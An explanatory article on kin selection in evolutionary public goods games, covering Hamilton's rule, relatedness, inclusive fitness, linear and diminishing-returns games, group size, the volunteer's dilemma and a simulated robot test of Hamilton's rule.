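# Kin selection and relatedness in evolutionary public goods games: when costly helping is favoured

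## What relatedness adds to the gain from helping

Kin selection is natural selection that acts on a trait through its effects on the carrier's relatives. Biologists use it to explain help that reduces the helper's own number of offspring, such as when a sterile worker termite tends a queen's brood, a bird draws a predator's attention with an alarm call, or a bacterium releases an enzyme that its neighbours can also use. In many such cases the help reaches a whole group, and what one helper adds may depend on how many others are helping. Theorists usually model this situation as a public goods game. When the players are relatives, whether selection favours helping despite non-helpers sharing the benefit depends on relatedness and on how the benefit grows as more players help.

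### The game and its dilemma

A public goods game has n players, each of whom either helps or defects. A helper bears a cost to produce a benefit that the whole group shares, so defectors benefit without bearing that cost. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* (dos Santos, Ghoul and West, 2018) describes such a game among bacteria, in which a cell that secretes a useful molecule bears the cost of making it, and every cell on the patch, including cheats, gets an equal share of the benefit.

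*Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann, 2019) uses a notation that allows the benefit to depend on the number of helpers in any way. In a group of n players, a_k is the payoff to a helper when k of its n − 1 co-players also help, and b_k is the payoff to a defector when k of its co-players help. For example, each member of a group of three might receive 3 units of benefit if one member helps, 5 if two help and 6 if all three help, with each helper bearing a cost of 4. Payoffs are changes from some baseline number of offspring.

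| Co-players who help (k) | Helper's payoff a_k | Defector's payoff b_k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 |

Whatever the other two do, a player gets more by defecting. Yet three helpers end up with 2 each and three defectors with nothing. This conflict between what pays the individual and what pays the group is the social dilemma, and if players meet at random and share no recent ancestry, selection eliminates helping from this game. (A milder version exists. Had the first helper's contribution been worth more than 4 to the helper itself, a player surrounded by defectors would do better to help.)

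### Hamilton's rule

Helping brings a larger gain when the recipients are relatives. J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, which Birch and Okasha (2015) quote as the pithiest expression of the idea. Ronald Fisher had come close to it in 1930, when he tried to explain why some insects taste bad. A bird has to bite one before it learns to avoid the rest, so the bitten insect gains little, but its nearby siblings survive. Fisher valued protecting a brother at half as much as protecting oneself, and added that the protection extends to a brood that may be large. W. D. Hamilton developed the idea into a general theory, and acknowledged both men in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (Hamilton, 1964).

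The reasoning starts from copies of a gene. A gene spreads if its carriers between them leave more copies than the carriers of its rivals, and it makes no difference which carrier's offspring the copies end up in. Take a gene that makes an animal give up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more. The sibling has a one-half chance of having inherited the same gene from the same parent, so its three extra offspring are worth one and a half of the helper's own. The gene comes out ahead by half an offspring, although the individual that helped is worse off. In general, if help costs the helper c offspring, gives the recipient b, and the two have relatedness r, selection favours the help when

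rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) wrote it as a ratio, with the recipient's gain divided by the helper's loss having to exceed 1/r. This threshold is two for a full sibling, four for a half-sibling and eight for a first cousin. An animal that dies to save two brothers, as in Haldane's example, therefore only breaks even, and selection in Hamilton's model favours the sacrifice only if it saves more than two. Biologists still argue over how far the rule holds when the effects of several helpers don't simply add up, but its logic for simple, additive help is secure.

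### Two definitions of relatedness

Hamilton calculated relatedness, r, from the family tree. It is the fraction of a relative's genes expected to be identical by descent with one's own, meaning that both copies come from a single copy in a common ancestor. Dos Santos and colleagues define r without a pedigree, as the share of helpers among a helper's co-players minus the share of helpers among a defector's co-players. This difference is zero in randomly formed groups.

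A little algebra connects the two. Let p be the share of helpers in the whole population. With probability r a co-player carries the same ancestral gene as the focal player and therefore behaves alike. With probability 1 − r its gene is a random draw from the population, and it helps with probability p. So

- a helper's co-player helps with probability r + (1 − r)p,
- a defector's co-player helps with probability (1 − r)p,

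and the difference is r, whatever the value of p. Among full siblings in a population with 10 per cent helpers, the two probabilities are 55 and 5 per cent. dos Santos and colleagues checked the match by simulation. They filled patches with ten cells drawn from a hundred founders, one of which arrived early and left more descendants than the rest, and calculated r as the chance that two cells on a patch came from the same founder. They then ran the model with two types that did not differ in fitness and measured the difference in helpers met. The two numbers agreed across the range from r near 0 to r = 1.

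The agreement between the difference in helpers met and the probability of shared descent depends on the random draw. Strong selection disrupts it because a fast-spreading gene appears in some relatives more often than the pedigree implies. Hamilton offered his coefficients only as a good approximation for slow selection. He also excluded new mutations, which siblings may or may not share depending on where in the parent's germ line the change occurred. Unlike a probability of shared descent, the difference in helpers met can be negative, which happens when group members resemble each other less than random pairs do.

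The same algebra shows why selection does not favour helping everyone in a species, even though its members have the great majority of their genes in common. A gene that every member carries has no rival variant, so helping cannot make it more common. For a gene that does vary, suppose p, the frequency of helpers, is 99 per cent. A helper's full sibling then helps with probability 99.5 per cent and a defector's with probability 49.5 per cent, so the difference is still one half. A stranger helps with probability 99 per cent whether the actor is a helper or a defector, so the difference is zero. Hamilton explained why only the difference matters by splitting every effect on a relative in two. A share r falls on genes identical by descent with the actor's. The remaining 1 − r adds or removes genes "in the ratio in which the gene-pool already possesses them", and so cannot make one variant more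 common relative to another. He called this the diluting effect. It alters how fast gene frequencies change but not the direction of change.

### Counting each offspring once

Hamilton's rule counts the effects of an actor's behaviour, which are the offspring it loses by helping and the offspring others gain. The total fitness counted this way is inclusive fitness. Hamilton described it as personal fitness "first stripped and then augmented". One removes the neighbours' effects on the individual's number of offspring, then adds the individual's effects on theirs, each multiplied by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, specify more exactly what to remove. They remove only the effects particular to the individual's own neighbours and keep the effects of conditions that everyone in the population faces, such as the usual level of competition for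 nest sites. A carrier of a helping gene tends to have unusual neighbours, since its relatives often carry the gene too.

Adding the help a carrier gives to the help it receives counts some offspring twice. Wild and West demonstrate the error with a gene that makes each carrier give up c offspring and give its full siblings b extra offspring in total. On average, half of a carrier's siblings share the gene, so the carrier also receives help worth b/2. Its own number of offspring therefore changes by b/2 − c, which already includes all of the gene's effects on its carriers. Adding the siblings' extra offspring, weighted by relatedness, adds another b/2 and wrongly implies that the gene spreads whenever b exceeds c. With c = 1 and b = 1.5, the mistaken calculation gives a gain of 0.5, but the correct one gives a loss of 0.25, so the gene declines. The mistake is easy to make in a verbal argument.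 *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* (Levin, Caro and colleagues, 2019) identifies it in a debate over whether parents' changing partners makes their young beg less honestly.

Fromhage and Jennions rejected this stripping in 2019. They proposed that an individual's total should include all its own offspring, even those it owes to help, and called the result folk inclusive fitness. Part of their case, developed in later work with colleagues, rests on the termite queen. She cannot breed without workers, so stripping away their contribution would seem to leave her with no fitness. Wild and West reply that this strips too much. They compare the queen's position with what would happen if she and a worker swapped roles. She would lose her whole brood and gain only a related worker's brood, counted at a discount. They add that folk inclusive fitness double counts unless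 it is compared with its value if only the actor had behaved differently. Fromhage and Jennions do make this correction, and with it the two measures give the same prediction in Wild and West's worked example of offspring leaving a crowded birthplace. The disagreement is mostly about which quantity should be called fitness. To predict selection, both sides change one individual's behaviour, hold everyone else's fixed, and add up the consequences.

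### From one switch to the direction of selection

A game makes that procedure easy to carry out. Imagine a defector with k helpers among its n − 1 co-players, and let it switch to helping while the others carry on as before. Its own payoff goes from b_k to a_k, which gives the direct gain from switching:

d_k = a_k − b_k.

The switch also affects everyone else. Each of the k helping co-players used to have k − 1 helpers among its own co-players and now has k, so its payoff changes by a_k − a_(k−1). Each of the n − 1 − k defecting co-players used to face k helpers and now faces k + 1, a change of b_(k+1) − b_k. Added together these make the indirect gain from switching:

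e_k = k(a_k − a_(k−1)) + (n − 1 − k)(b_(k+1) − b_k).

Relatedness enters as the weight on this second quantity, and the result is the inclusive gain from switching:

f_k = d_k + κe_k.

The weight κ is scaled relatedness. It equals r when offspring compete across the whole population, but differs from r when relatives compete with one another locally. The terms −d_k and e_k, which may vary with the number of other helpers, correspond to the cost c and the benefit b in Hamilton's rule.

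In the group of three above, a lone helper loses 1 and gives the other two 3 each, so d_0 = −1 and e_0 = 6. With one helper already present, d_1 = −2 and e_1 = 4. With two, d_2 = −3 and e_2 = 2. For κ = 1/2, the inclusive gains f_0, f_1 and f_2 are 2, 0 and −2. Relatedness therefore makes the first helper's contribution worth making, but not the third's.

No player knows in advance how many helpers it will meet, so the last step is an average. Peña and colleagues assume that every member of the population helps with the same probability z, apart from mutants that help with the slightly different probability z + δ. For small δ the number of helpers among the co-players follows a binomial distribution, the one that governs the number of heads in n − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability z. Averaging f_k over it gives the gain function:

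G(z) = Σ C(n−1, k) z^k (1 − z)^(n−1−k) f_k, with the sum running from k = 0 to n − 1.

Here C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k co-players out of n − 1. If G(z) is positive, a mutant that helps slightly more than the rest is more likely to take over the population than a mutant with no effect. If G(z) is negative, the same is true of a mutant that helps slightly less. In the example with κ = 1/2, G(z) = 2(1 − z)² − 2z² = 2 − 4z, so selection raises the level of helping when z is below 1/2 and lowers it when z is above 1/2. With κ = 0, G(z) = −1 − 2z, which is negative at every level of helping.

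Peña and colleagues derive the formula by counting the help a player receives. They write a player's expected payoff in terms of its own probability of helping and the average probability among its co-players, and calculate how the payoff responds to each. The response to the player's own probability is the average of d_k. The response to the co-players' probability is what the player gains when all of them help a little more. This equals the average of e_k, which is what the co-players together gain when only the player helps a little more, because n − 1 co-players each doing something for one player amounts to the same as one player doing it for n − 1 co-players. The effect can be counted as help received or as help given, but including both would count it twice.

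The formula assumes that individuals are haploid (they carry one copy of each gene) and live in groups of constant size, that payoffs translate into numbers of offspring before competition, and that κ does not change as helping evolves. The most important assumption is that mutants differ only slightly from residents. This removes every term in which two or more co-players deviate at once, so a single pairwise coefficient suffices even in a large group. If the population instead consists of outright helpers and defectors, pairwise relatedness is still enough when the game is linear, as dos Santos and colleagues note of their own linear game, but generally not when the benefit curve is nonlinear.

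### Four outcomes, and some others

At z = 0 a player meets no helpers, so only the first term of the average remains and G(0) = f_0. At z = 1 a player meets only helpers, so G(1) = f_(n−1). A population of defectors therefore resists invasion by slightly more helpful mutants if f_0 is negative, and a population of helpers resists invasion by slightly less helpful mutants if f_(n−1) is positive.

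When the curve crosses zero at most once, these two signs determine the outcome. Helping dominates if both are positive, meaning that selection favours it however common it is, and defection dominates if both are negative. If the sign is positive at z = 0 and negative at z = 1, helping increases when rare and decreases when common, so any mixed population settles at a stable intermediate level of helping (coexistence). The reverse combination gives bistability, where all-help and all-defect are both stable and a population reaches one or the other depending on which side of an unstable intermediate threshold it starts.

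All four can occur in a group of three where each helper gives up 4 and every member receives 6 if all three help. The cases need to differ only in relatedness and in how the benefit reaches 6 as more members help.

| Benefit to each member from 1, 2, 3 helpers | κ | f_0, f_1, f_2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 3/4 | 1, 1, 1 | Helping dominates |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1/4 | −1, −1, −1 | Defection dominates |
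| 3, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 2, 0, −2 | Coexistence at z = 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1/2 | −2, 0, 2 | Bistability, threshold at z = 0.5 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 1/2 | −2, 4, −2 | All-defect stable below z ≈ 0.21; helping settles at z ≈ 0.79 above it |

The last row fits none of the four cases. The gain is negative at both ends, as it is when defection dominates, yet a population that starts with enough helping keeps a good deal of it. Peña and colleagues call this bistable coexistence. Predicting such cases requires the whole sequence from f_0 to f_(n−1). In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) proved for unrelated players that the number of times the gain function crosses zero equals the number of sign changes in the sequence of gains, ignoring zeros, or is smaller by an even number. The result also holds for relatives, with f_k in place of d_k.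 We can therefore tell without solving for the roots that a sequence with no sign change guarantees dominance and that one with a single change guarantees coexistence or bistability.

When the inclusive gains change sign twice, G(z) can cross zero twice or not at all, and relatedness can decide which. If κ is lowered from 1/2 to 1/4 in the last game of the table, the inclusive gains become −2.5, 2 and −2.5. Their signs are the same as before, but G(z) = −2.5 + 9z − 9z² is now negative for every z, so defection dominates.

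## Equal returns from every helper: the linear public goods game

In the simplest public goods game, every helper adds the same amount. A helper incurs a cost c and produces a benefit b, which is split equally among the n members of the group, including the helper. Each contribution therefore gives every member b/n, regardless of how many others help. If offspring compete across the whole population, so that κ = r, we can derive the condition for helping in a few lines.

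### One critical relatedness

When k co-players help, a helper's payoff is a_k = (k + 1)b/n − c and a defector's is b_k = kb/n. A player that switches from defecting to helping changes its own payoff by

d_k = b/n − c.

It also adds b/n to the payoff of each of its n − 1 co-players, helpers and defectors alike, so the indirect gain is

e_k = (n − 1)b/n.

Neither expression contains k. Selection favours helping when the first plus r times the second is positive:

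−c + b/n + r(n − 1)b/n > 0.

As dos Santos and colleagues note, this is Hamilton's rule with a net cost of c − b/n and a benefit to others of (n − 1)b/n.

Since the inclusive gain is the same for every k, its average is the same at every level of helping, and the gain function is a horizontal line. It cannot cross zero, which rules out both coexistence and bistability. Helping dominates if r is above

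r* = (nc − b)/((n − 1)b),

and defection dominates if r is below it.

With n = 5, b = 3 and c = 1, every member gets 0.6 from each helper, so a player that switches to helping loses 0.4 and its four co-players gain 2.4 in total. The critical relatedness is 0.4/2.4 = 1/6. Selection therefore favours helping among half-siblings (r = 1/4) but eliminates it among first cousins (r = 1/8), even though five helpers would end up with 2 each and five defectors with nothing.

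Comparing outright helpers with outright defectors gives the same answer. In the earlier case of full siblings and 10 per cent helpers, a helper's co-players help with probability 0.55 and a defector's with probability 0.05. The helper has 2.2 helping co-players on average and a payoff of 0.6 × 3.2 − 1 = 0.92, while the defector's payoff is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. When 90 per cent of the population helps, both payoffs are higher, at 1.88 and 1.08, but the helper's advantage is still 0.8.

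van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, proved that this works however the groups form. In a linear game Hamilton's rule gives the direction of selection, with r measured as the difference in helpers met, and the proof does not need the two types to be nearly alike. The reason is that a player's expected payoff depends only on the average number of helpers around it. Whether those helpers come in clusters or spread evenly across groups makes no difference to that average, so a coefficient for pairs is enough. The theorem even allows b and c to change with the share of helpers in the whole population. The rule then still gives the right direction at each frequency, although the direction may change as helpers spread.

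dos Santos and colleagues also used their simulated patches to check the condition. The cells on each patch multiplied for ten generations before their descendants dispersed, and mutation could turn helpers into defectors and back. Across the whole range of relatedness, helping evolved almost exactly where the condition predicts. The small discrepancy, mostly at low relatedness, was in favour of helping. Cells on a patch became more closely related as they multiplied, whereas the prediction used their relatedness at the start.

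Schonmann, Vicente and Boyd (2012), in *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele*, point out that under weak selection the linear game also cannot produce the stable mixtures of helpers and defectors that are common in nature, because one type always replaces the other. Earlier work had tried to explain these mixtures by strong selection. Schonmann and colleagues show that nonlinear returns can produce them even when selection is weak.

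### Group size

Whether larger groups make it harder for helping to evolve depends on how the benefit changes as members join. If the total benefit is fixed, as when a helper brings home a set amount of food, each member's share shrinks as the group grows. If the benefit per member is fixed, as with an alarm call that everyone hears equally well, each newcomer adds to the total. The table compares a fixed total benefit of 3 with a fixed benefit of 0.6 per member, which are equal in a group of five. The cost of helping is 1 throughout.

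| Group size n | Total of 3: direct gain, indirect gain | Critical r | 0.6 per member: direct gain, indirect gain | Critical r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | −0.33 | −0.4, 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0, 2 | 0 | −0.4, 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | −0.4, 2.4 | 0.17 | −0.4, 2.4 | 0.17 |
| 10 | −0.7, 2.7 | 0.26 | −0.4, 5.4 | 0.07 |
| 100 | −0.97, 2.97 | 0.33 | −0.4, 59.4 | 0.007 |

With a fixed total benefit, the critical relatedness rises with group size and levels off at c/b, here one third. In *When is bigger better?*, Powers and Lehmann (2016) attribute this trend to the helper's own share shrinking as 1/n and the benefit to the rest of the group rising towards a ceiling. With a fixed benefit per member, the critical relatedness falls towards zero as the group grows, because one act of help reaches more relatives at the same cost to the helper.

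Among unrelated players, only the helper's direct gain matters. Group size then makes no difference if the benefit per member is fixed, but if the total benefit is fixed, helping is favoured only in groups smaller than b/c. *Group size effects in social evolution* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2018) analyses games with a shared total separately because their gains from switching change with group size.

The table treats relatedness as independent of group size, but in nature the two are often linked. Powers and Lehmann explain that when few offspring leave their birthplace, relatedness falls roughly as 1/n, because two members of a large group are less likely to share a recent ancestor. Suppose r is 1/2 in a group of five and falls in proportion to 1/(n − 1) in larger groups. If each helper provides 0.6 to every member, the inclusive gain is 0.8 at every size, because the larger number of recipients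 exactly offsets their lower relatedness. If each helper instead provides a total of 3, shared equally among members, the inclusive gain is 9/n − 1, so selection disfavours helping in groups of more than nine.

Relatedness falls, though, when a group has more breeders, not when it merely has more animals. Full siblings have r = 1/2 whatever the size of their brood, and an insect colony can grow into the thousands without much change in relatedness if one or a few queens lay all the eggs. For full siblings and a total of 3, the inclusive gain is 0.5 + 1.5/n, which stays positive however large the brood.

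### When the helper gets no share

A honeybee that stings an intruder dies, so it gets none of the protection it provides. Pepper (2000), in *Relatedness in Trait Group Models of Social Evolution*, calls such behaviour an other-only trait and uses the term whole-group trait for behaviour whose benefits the actor shares.

If the other n − 1 members split all of b, the direct gain is −c and the indirect gain is b. Selection then favours helping when rb > c, which is the two-player form of Hamilton's rule, and group size does not affect the condition. With b = 3 and c = 1, the critical relatedness is 1/3, twice its value in a group of five where the helper also receives a share. It is higher still if the helper's share is lost instead of going to the others. Each co-player in the group of five then receives 0.6 as before, so the indirect gain is 2.4 and the critical relatedness is 1/2.4, or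 about 0.42.

Schonmann and colleagues regard r > c/b as a demanding condition. They expect groups to meet it only if animals recognise their kin, the cost is very small relative to the benefit, or there is little migration between groups.

Any linear whole-group game has an other-only equivalent. van Veelen converts one into the other by subtracting the helper's own share from its cost, so that the game with n = 5, b = 3 and c = 1 becomes an other-only game with a cost of 0.4 and a benefit of 2.4. One can also leave the cost alone and count the helper among its own recipients. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its average relatedness to the whole group is

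R = 1/n + r(n − 1)/n,

and the condition becomes Rb > c. At the critical value r = 1/6 in the group of five, R is 1/3, which is c/b.

The two ways of counting have caused some confusion because r and R behave differently. Pepper found that relatedness for a whole-group trait depends on group size and can be positive even when similar individuals do not tend to group together. In randomly formed groups, for example, r is zero but R is 1/n. Van Veelen shows that r cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), the value at which R is zero, so R cannot be negative.

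### Help that repays its cost

In groups smaller than b/c, a helper's share of the benefit from its own contribution exceeds the cost. Biologists call such help weakly altruistic, and call help that leaves the helper with a net loss strongly altruistic. Both terms come from D. S. Wilson's work in the 1970s.

A weakly altruistic helper still gets less than the defectors in its group. In a pair with b = 3 and c = 1, a helper that meets a defector ends up with 0.5 and the defector with 1.5. Yet helping spreads even if pairs form at random, because when helpers are rare, most defectors meet other defectors and get nothing, so the helper does better than the average defector. Strong altruism cannot spread this way. In van Veelen's analysis, a strongly altruistic trait needs helpers to meet helpers more often than defectors do, while a weakly altruistic one succeeds because of its effect on the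 actor. The success of helping in randomly formed groups is therefore not evidence of kin selection. Even complete relatedness does not favour helping when c exceeds b, since the inclusive gain at r = 1 is b − c.

Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, expressed the difference as growth rates in a model that Hamilton published in 1975. In the model, random groups form, their members compete with each other to reproduce, and the offspring enter a common pool from which the next groups form. Every individual has a baseline fitness of 1. If reproduction is asexual, the number of rare helpers changes each generation by a factor of 1 − c when they get no share of their own contribution, and by 1 − c + b/n when they do. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, helpers without a share decline by 10 per cent a generation. With a share, they decline by 4 per cent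 in groups of five and increase by 5 per cent in pairs.

Fontanari and Santos also found an exception. Strong altruism can evolve in random groups if every offspring needs two different parents from the same group. In a pair, both members must be the parents of all the offspring, so a defector cannot turn its higher fitness into a larger share of them. A helper and a defector together produce b − c more offspring than two defectors would, and half of that increase counts towards the helper. With the same numbers, rare helpers now increase by 10 per cent a generation, although they get no share of the benefit they produce. The effect is weaker in larger groups, but helping can still take over if its cost is small and the benefit is many times larger. The effect disappears if individuals can also mate with themselves.

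This does not contradict the linear condition, in which each player's payoff is its own number of offspring. Under the mating rule, the two are no longer the same, and a helper in a pair gets back enough of the benefit to make up for what it loses by helping.

### Foraging robots

In animals, b and c are hard to measure well enough to test whether helping begins to spread at the predicted relatedness. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by evolving robots whose costs and benefits they could set. Evolving real robots for hundreds of generations was impractical, so they used a physics-based simulation of a small wheeled robot. In earlier work, real robots had behaved similarly when given controllers evolved this way.

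An arena with one white wall and three black ones held eight robots and eight food items. A robot earned a reward by pushing an item to the white wall, and could either keep the reward, worth c, or give it up so that the other seven robots split a benefit b. This is the other-only game, in which robots are predicted to switch to sharing at r = c/b. A neural network controlled how each robot steered and whether it shared. The network had 33 connection weights, each with its own gene.

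Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to the total value of the food it kept and the food its group mates shared with it. Waibel and colleagues call this total inclusive fitness, but Hamilton would have called it personal fitness because it counts help received. Selected genomes from the whole population then mixed at random, so relatives did not compete with one another locally.

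The experimenters set relatedness by cloning. Groups with eight copies of one genome had r = 1, and groups with eight genomes drawn at random had r = 0. Intermediate values came from mixing clones in different proportions. In a group with seven copies of one genome and one of another, 21 of the 28 possible pairs are identical, which gives r = 0.75. Groups with clones in the proportions 6:1:1 and 3:3:2 had relatedness of about 0.54 and 0.25. Waibel and colleagues combined these five levels with five cost-to-benefit ratios, the lowest being 0.01, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

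Robots shared about half of their food at the start. By the end, sharing was rare wherever r was below c/b and common wherever r was above it. At the lowest cost, robots shared nearly everything in all the related groups and almost nothing in the unrelated ones. The levels of relatedness were about a quarter apart, so these results alone show only roughly where the switch occurs. The treatments in which r equalled c/b give better evidence of where it lies. If selection is neutral there, sharing should drift up in some populations and down in others. Average sharing in these treatments did not differ significantly from the initial one half, and the standardised variance between populations was 0.204, more than ten times as high as in the other treatments.

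The match is also informative because the robots' genetics had complications that many derivations of Hamilton's rule assume are absent. In the two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined, over 40 per cent of single mutations of medium size changed a robot's foraging performance by more than 25 per cent. Mutations often affected both foraging and sharing, and in nearly 60 per cent of cases the effect of one mutation depended on another gene.

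The experiment, however, made payoffs additive by design. A shared item was worth b/7 to each of the other robots however many of them shared, and the robot that gave it up always lost c. Waibel and colleagues argue that interactions between genes within a robot are conceptually similar to interactions between the contributions of different robots, but the interactions between genes affect what a robot does, not what a shared item is worth. The experiment therefore leaves open whether pairwise relatedness predicts the outcome when one helper's contribution changes the value of another's. This matters for applying the result to animals and microbes because, as Powers and Lehmann observe, it is hard to find a real group whose output rises in proportion to the total help its members give.

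## Diminishing returns: yeast, wasp nests and the volunteer's dilemma

In many groups the first helper makes the most difference. One sentry spots most predators, so a second helps only with those the first misses. Peña and colleagues model these diminishing returns by having the first helper add β to every member's benefit, the second βλ, and the (k+1)-th βλ^k, where λ is below 1. Each helper incurs a cost γ. Setting λ = 1 gives the linear game, and a λ above 1 would describe increasing returns, as in a hunt that needs several hunters.

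### The gain function

Suppose k co-players help and a defector switches to helping. It adds βλ^k to its own benefit and the same amount to the benefit of each of its n − 1 co-players, so

- the direct gain is d_k = βλ^k − γ,
- the indirect gain is e_k = (n − 1)βλ^k,
- the inclusive gain is f_k = −γ + [1 + κ(n − 1)]βλ^k.

To average f_k over the possible numbers of helpers, we only need the average of λ^k. Each co-player that helps multiplies the value of the next contribution by λ, and each one that defects leaves it unchanged. A co-player that helps with probability z therefore multiplies it by 1 − z + λz on average. The n − 1 co-players act independently, so their average effects multiply, and the gain function is

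G(z) = −γ + [1 + κ(n − 1)]β(1 − z + λz)^(n−1).

With λ below 1 and κ at or above zero, this falls steadily as z rises. It can cross zero only once, from positive to negative, so bistability is impossible. The values at z = 0 and z = 1 give the thresholds:

- Defection dominates if γ/β is at least 1 + κ(n − 1).
- Helping dominates if γ/β is at most λ^(n−1)[1 + κ(n − 1)].
- Between these two values helping and defection coexist.

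Setting G(z) to zero gives the stable level of helping in the third case:

z* = (1/(1 − λ)) × [1 − (γ/(β[1 + κ(n − 1)]))^(1/(n−1))].

Only this last formula depends on the exact geometric form. Motro proved in 1991 that any public goods game with a fixed cost and steadily diminishing returns has at most one intermediate equilibrium, as Peña and colleagues recount in their work on unrelated players.

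### Relatedness as a cut in the cost

Dividing G(z) by 1 + κ(n − 1) does not change its sign, and gives the gain function of a game between unrelated players in which the cost of helping is γ/[1 + κ(n − 1)] instead of γ. In a group of five with κ = 1/2, the divisor is 3, so relatives help at a cost of 6 units as often as strangers do at a cost of 2. Peña and colleagues show that this holds for a benefit curve of any shape, provided every member receives the same benefit. Relatedness can then make helping appear where defection would otherwise dominate, and can raise its level, but the returns still diminish.

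The table shows a group of five in which each contribution is worth half as much as the one before (λ = 0.5), with β = 1 and γ = 2.

| κ | Equivalent cost among strangers | f_0, f_1, f_2, f_3, f_4 | Stable level of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.88, −1.94 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0, −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1, −0.5, −1.25, −1.63, −1.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 3, 0.5, −0.75, −1.38, −1.69 | 0.41 |

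Selection eliminates helping when relatedness (κ) is 0.25 or lower. Above that value, the level of helping rises with relatedness but never reaches 1, because helping would dominate only if κ were at least 7.75, and κ cannot exceed 1.

Clones have no conflict of interest, but they do not all help, because further help soon adds less to the group than the helper loses. The first helper produces 5 units in total (1 for each of five members), the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, while each helper loses 2. A group therefore does best with exactly two helpers, which leaves its members with an average of 0.7 each. If all five helped, each would receive 1.94 and lose 2, and the group would be slightly worse off than if nobody had helped.

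The equilibrium of 0.41 gives an average of about two helpers. But the clones in this model cannot coordinate which two help, so some groups have too many helpers and others too few. The average payoff is therefore 0.54 instead of 0.7. No other probability of helping would give a higher average, because at κ = 1 the gain function is the slope of the group's mean payoff.

With diminishing returns, a group may also need less relatedness to do fairly well. In *Diminishing returns in social evolution* (2004), Foster modelled individuals that divide a fixed budget between competing with group mates and contributing to the group. He measured the group's performance as a fraction of what it would achieve without competition. When both kinds of investment bring linear returns, this fraction equals the average relatedness within the group. When competing brings diminishing returns, the fraction is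 higher. For example, if the reward for competing grows with the square root of the effort, a group with an average relatedness of 0.25 reaches 40 per cent instead of 25 per cent. Foster found a similar effect when the returns on cooperation diminish, and argued that competition often does only minor damage to social groups.

The five-player game only partly supports this. At κ = 0.5, members receive about three quarters of what clones receive, but at κ = 0.3 they receive only about a quarter, and at κ = 0.25 nothing. Diminishing returns make later helpers less important but do not reduce the first helper's cost, which in this game is worthwhile only among relatives.

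### When one helper is enough

Returns diminish most sharply when a single helper provides the whole benefit and any others add nothing. This case, λ = 0, is the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies it to animals that see a predator approaching. Any one of them can drive it off with an alarm call, at a cost γ to the caller. If none calls, every member of the group suffers damage β. Each animal would prefer another to call, but would call itself if it knew that no other would.

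The gain function becomes −γ + [1 + κ(n − 1)]β(1 − z)^(n−1). The last factor is the probability that none of the co-players calls, which is the only situation in which a call is useful. The stable probability of volunteering is

z* = 1 − (γ/(β[1 + κ(n − 1)]))^(1/(n−1)),

as long as γ/β is below 1 + κ(n − 1). In a group of five where a call costs half as much as the damage it prevents, unrelated animals volunteer with probability 0.16. The probability that nobody does is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent. With κ = 0.5, animals volunteer with probability 0.36 and the chance that nobody calls falls to 11 per cent. Even among clones it is about 6 per cent, because the only way to remove the risk without coordination would be for everyone to call every time, at five times the necessary cost.

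Strangers sometimes volunteer to call whenever calling would harm them less than having nobody call. Relatedness becomes necessary only when volunteering would do more harm than that. Archetti's example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When food runs out, its cells gather into a stalk that supports a ball of spores, and the cells that form the stalk die.

Relatedness is also necessary if the helper is never among those who benefit. Eshel and Motro (1988) studied such a case, the three brothers' problem, in which one brother is in danger and either of the other two could save him. Suppose one rescuer is enough, and the rescue is worth v to the brother in danger and costs the rescuer ε. A brother's help matters only if the other holds back, so if the other helps with probability z, the inclusive gain from helping is κv(1 − z) − ε. The stable probability of helping is therefore 1 −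 ε/(κv). With κ = 1/2 and ε = v/4, each potential rescuer helps half the time, and neither helps in a quarter of cases.

### Volunteers in larger groups

Archetti showed that as a group of unrelated animals grows, each animal becomes so much less willing to call that the probability that nobody calls rises. Relatedness can reverse this trend. The table gives this probability when the cost of calling is 0.3 and the damage to each member is 1 at every group size.

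| Group size | Unrelated | Relatedness 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 4% |
| 50 | 29% | 1% |

As the group grows, the risk among strangers approaches γ/β, here 30 per cent. Among siblings it rises at first and then falls, because each call protects more relatives at the same cost.

Archetti nevertheless concludes that large groups have a problem even when relatedness is high, and an intermediate group size is best. This conclusion also assumes that the damage to each member shrinks as the group grows, for example because a predator's attack is spread over more animals. If each additional member reduces the damage by 1 per cent, siblings with the same cost of calling run the lowest risk in a group of just under 100. In larger groups the damage falls faster than the number of protected relatives rises. Archetti found that the best size depends strongly on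 how quickly the damage falls and hardly at all on relatedness, unless relatedness is very low.

The result for siblings also assumes that relatedness stays the same as the group grows. If relatedness falls in proportion to 1/(n − 1), as it roughly does when groups grow by adding breeders, then κ(n − 1) is constant and the risk that nobody volunteers rises with group size, as it does among strangers.

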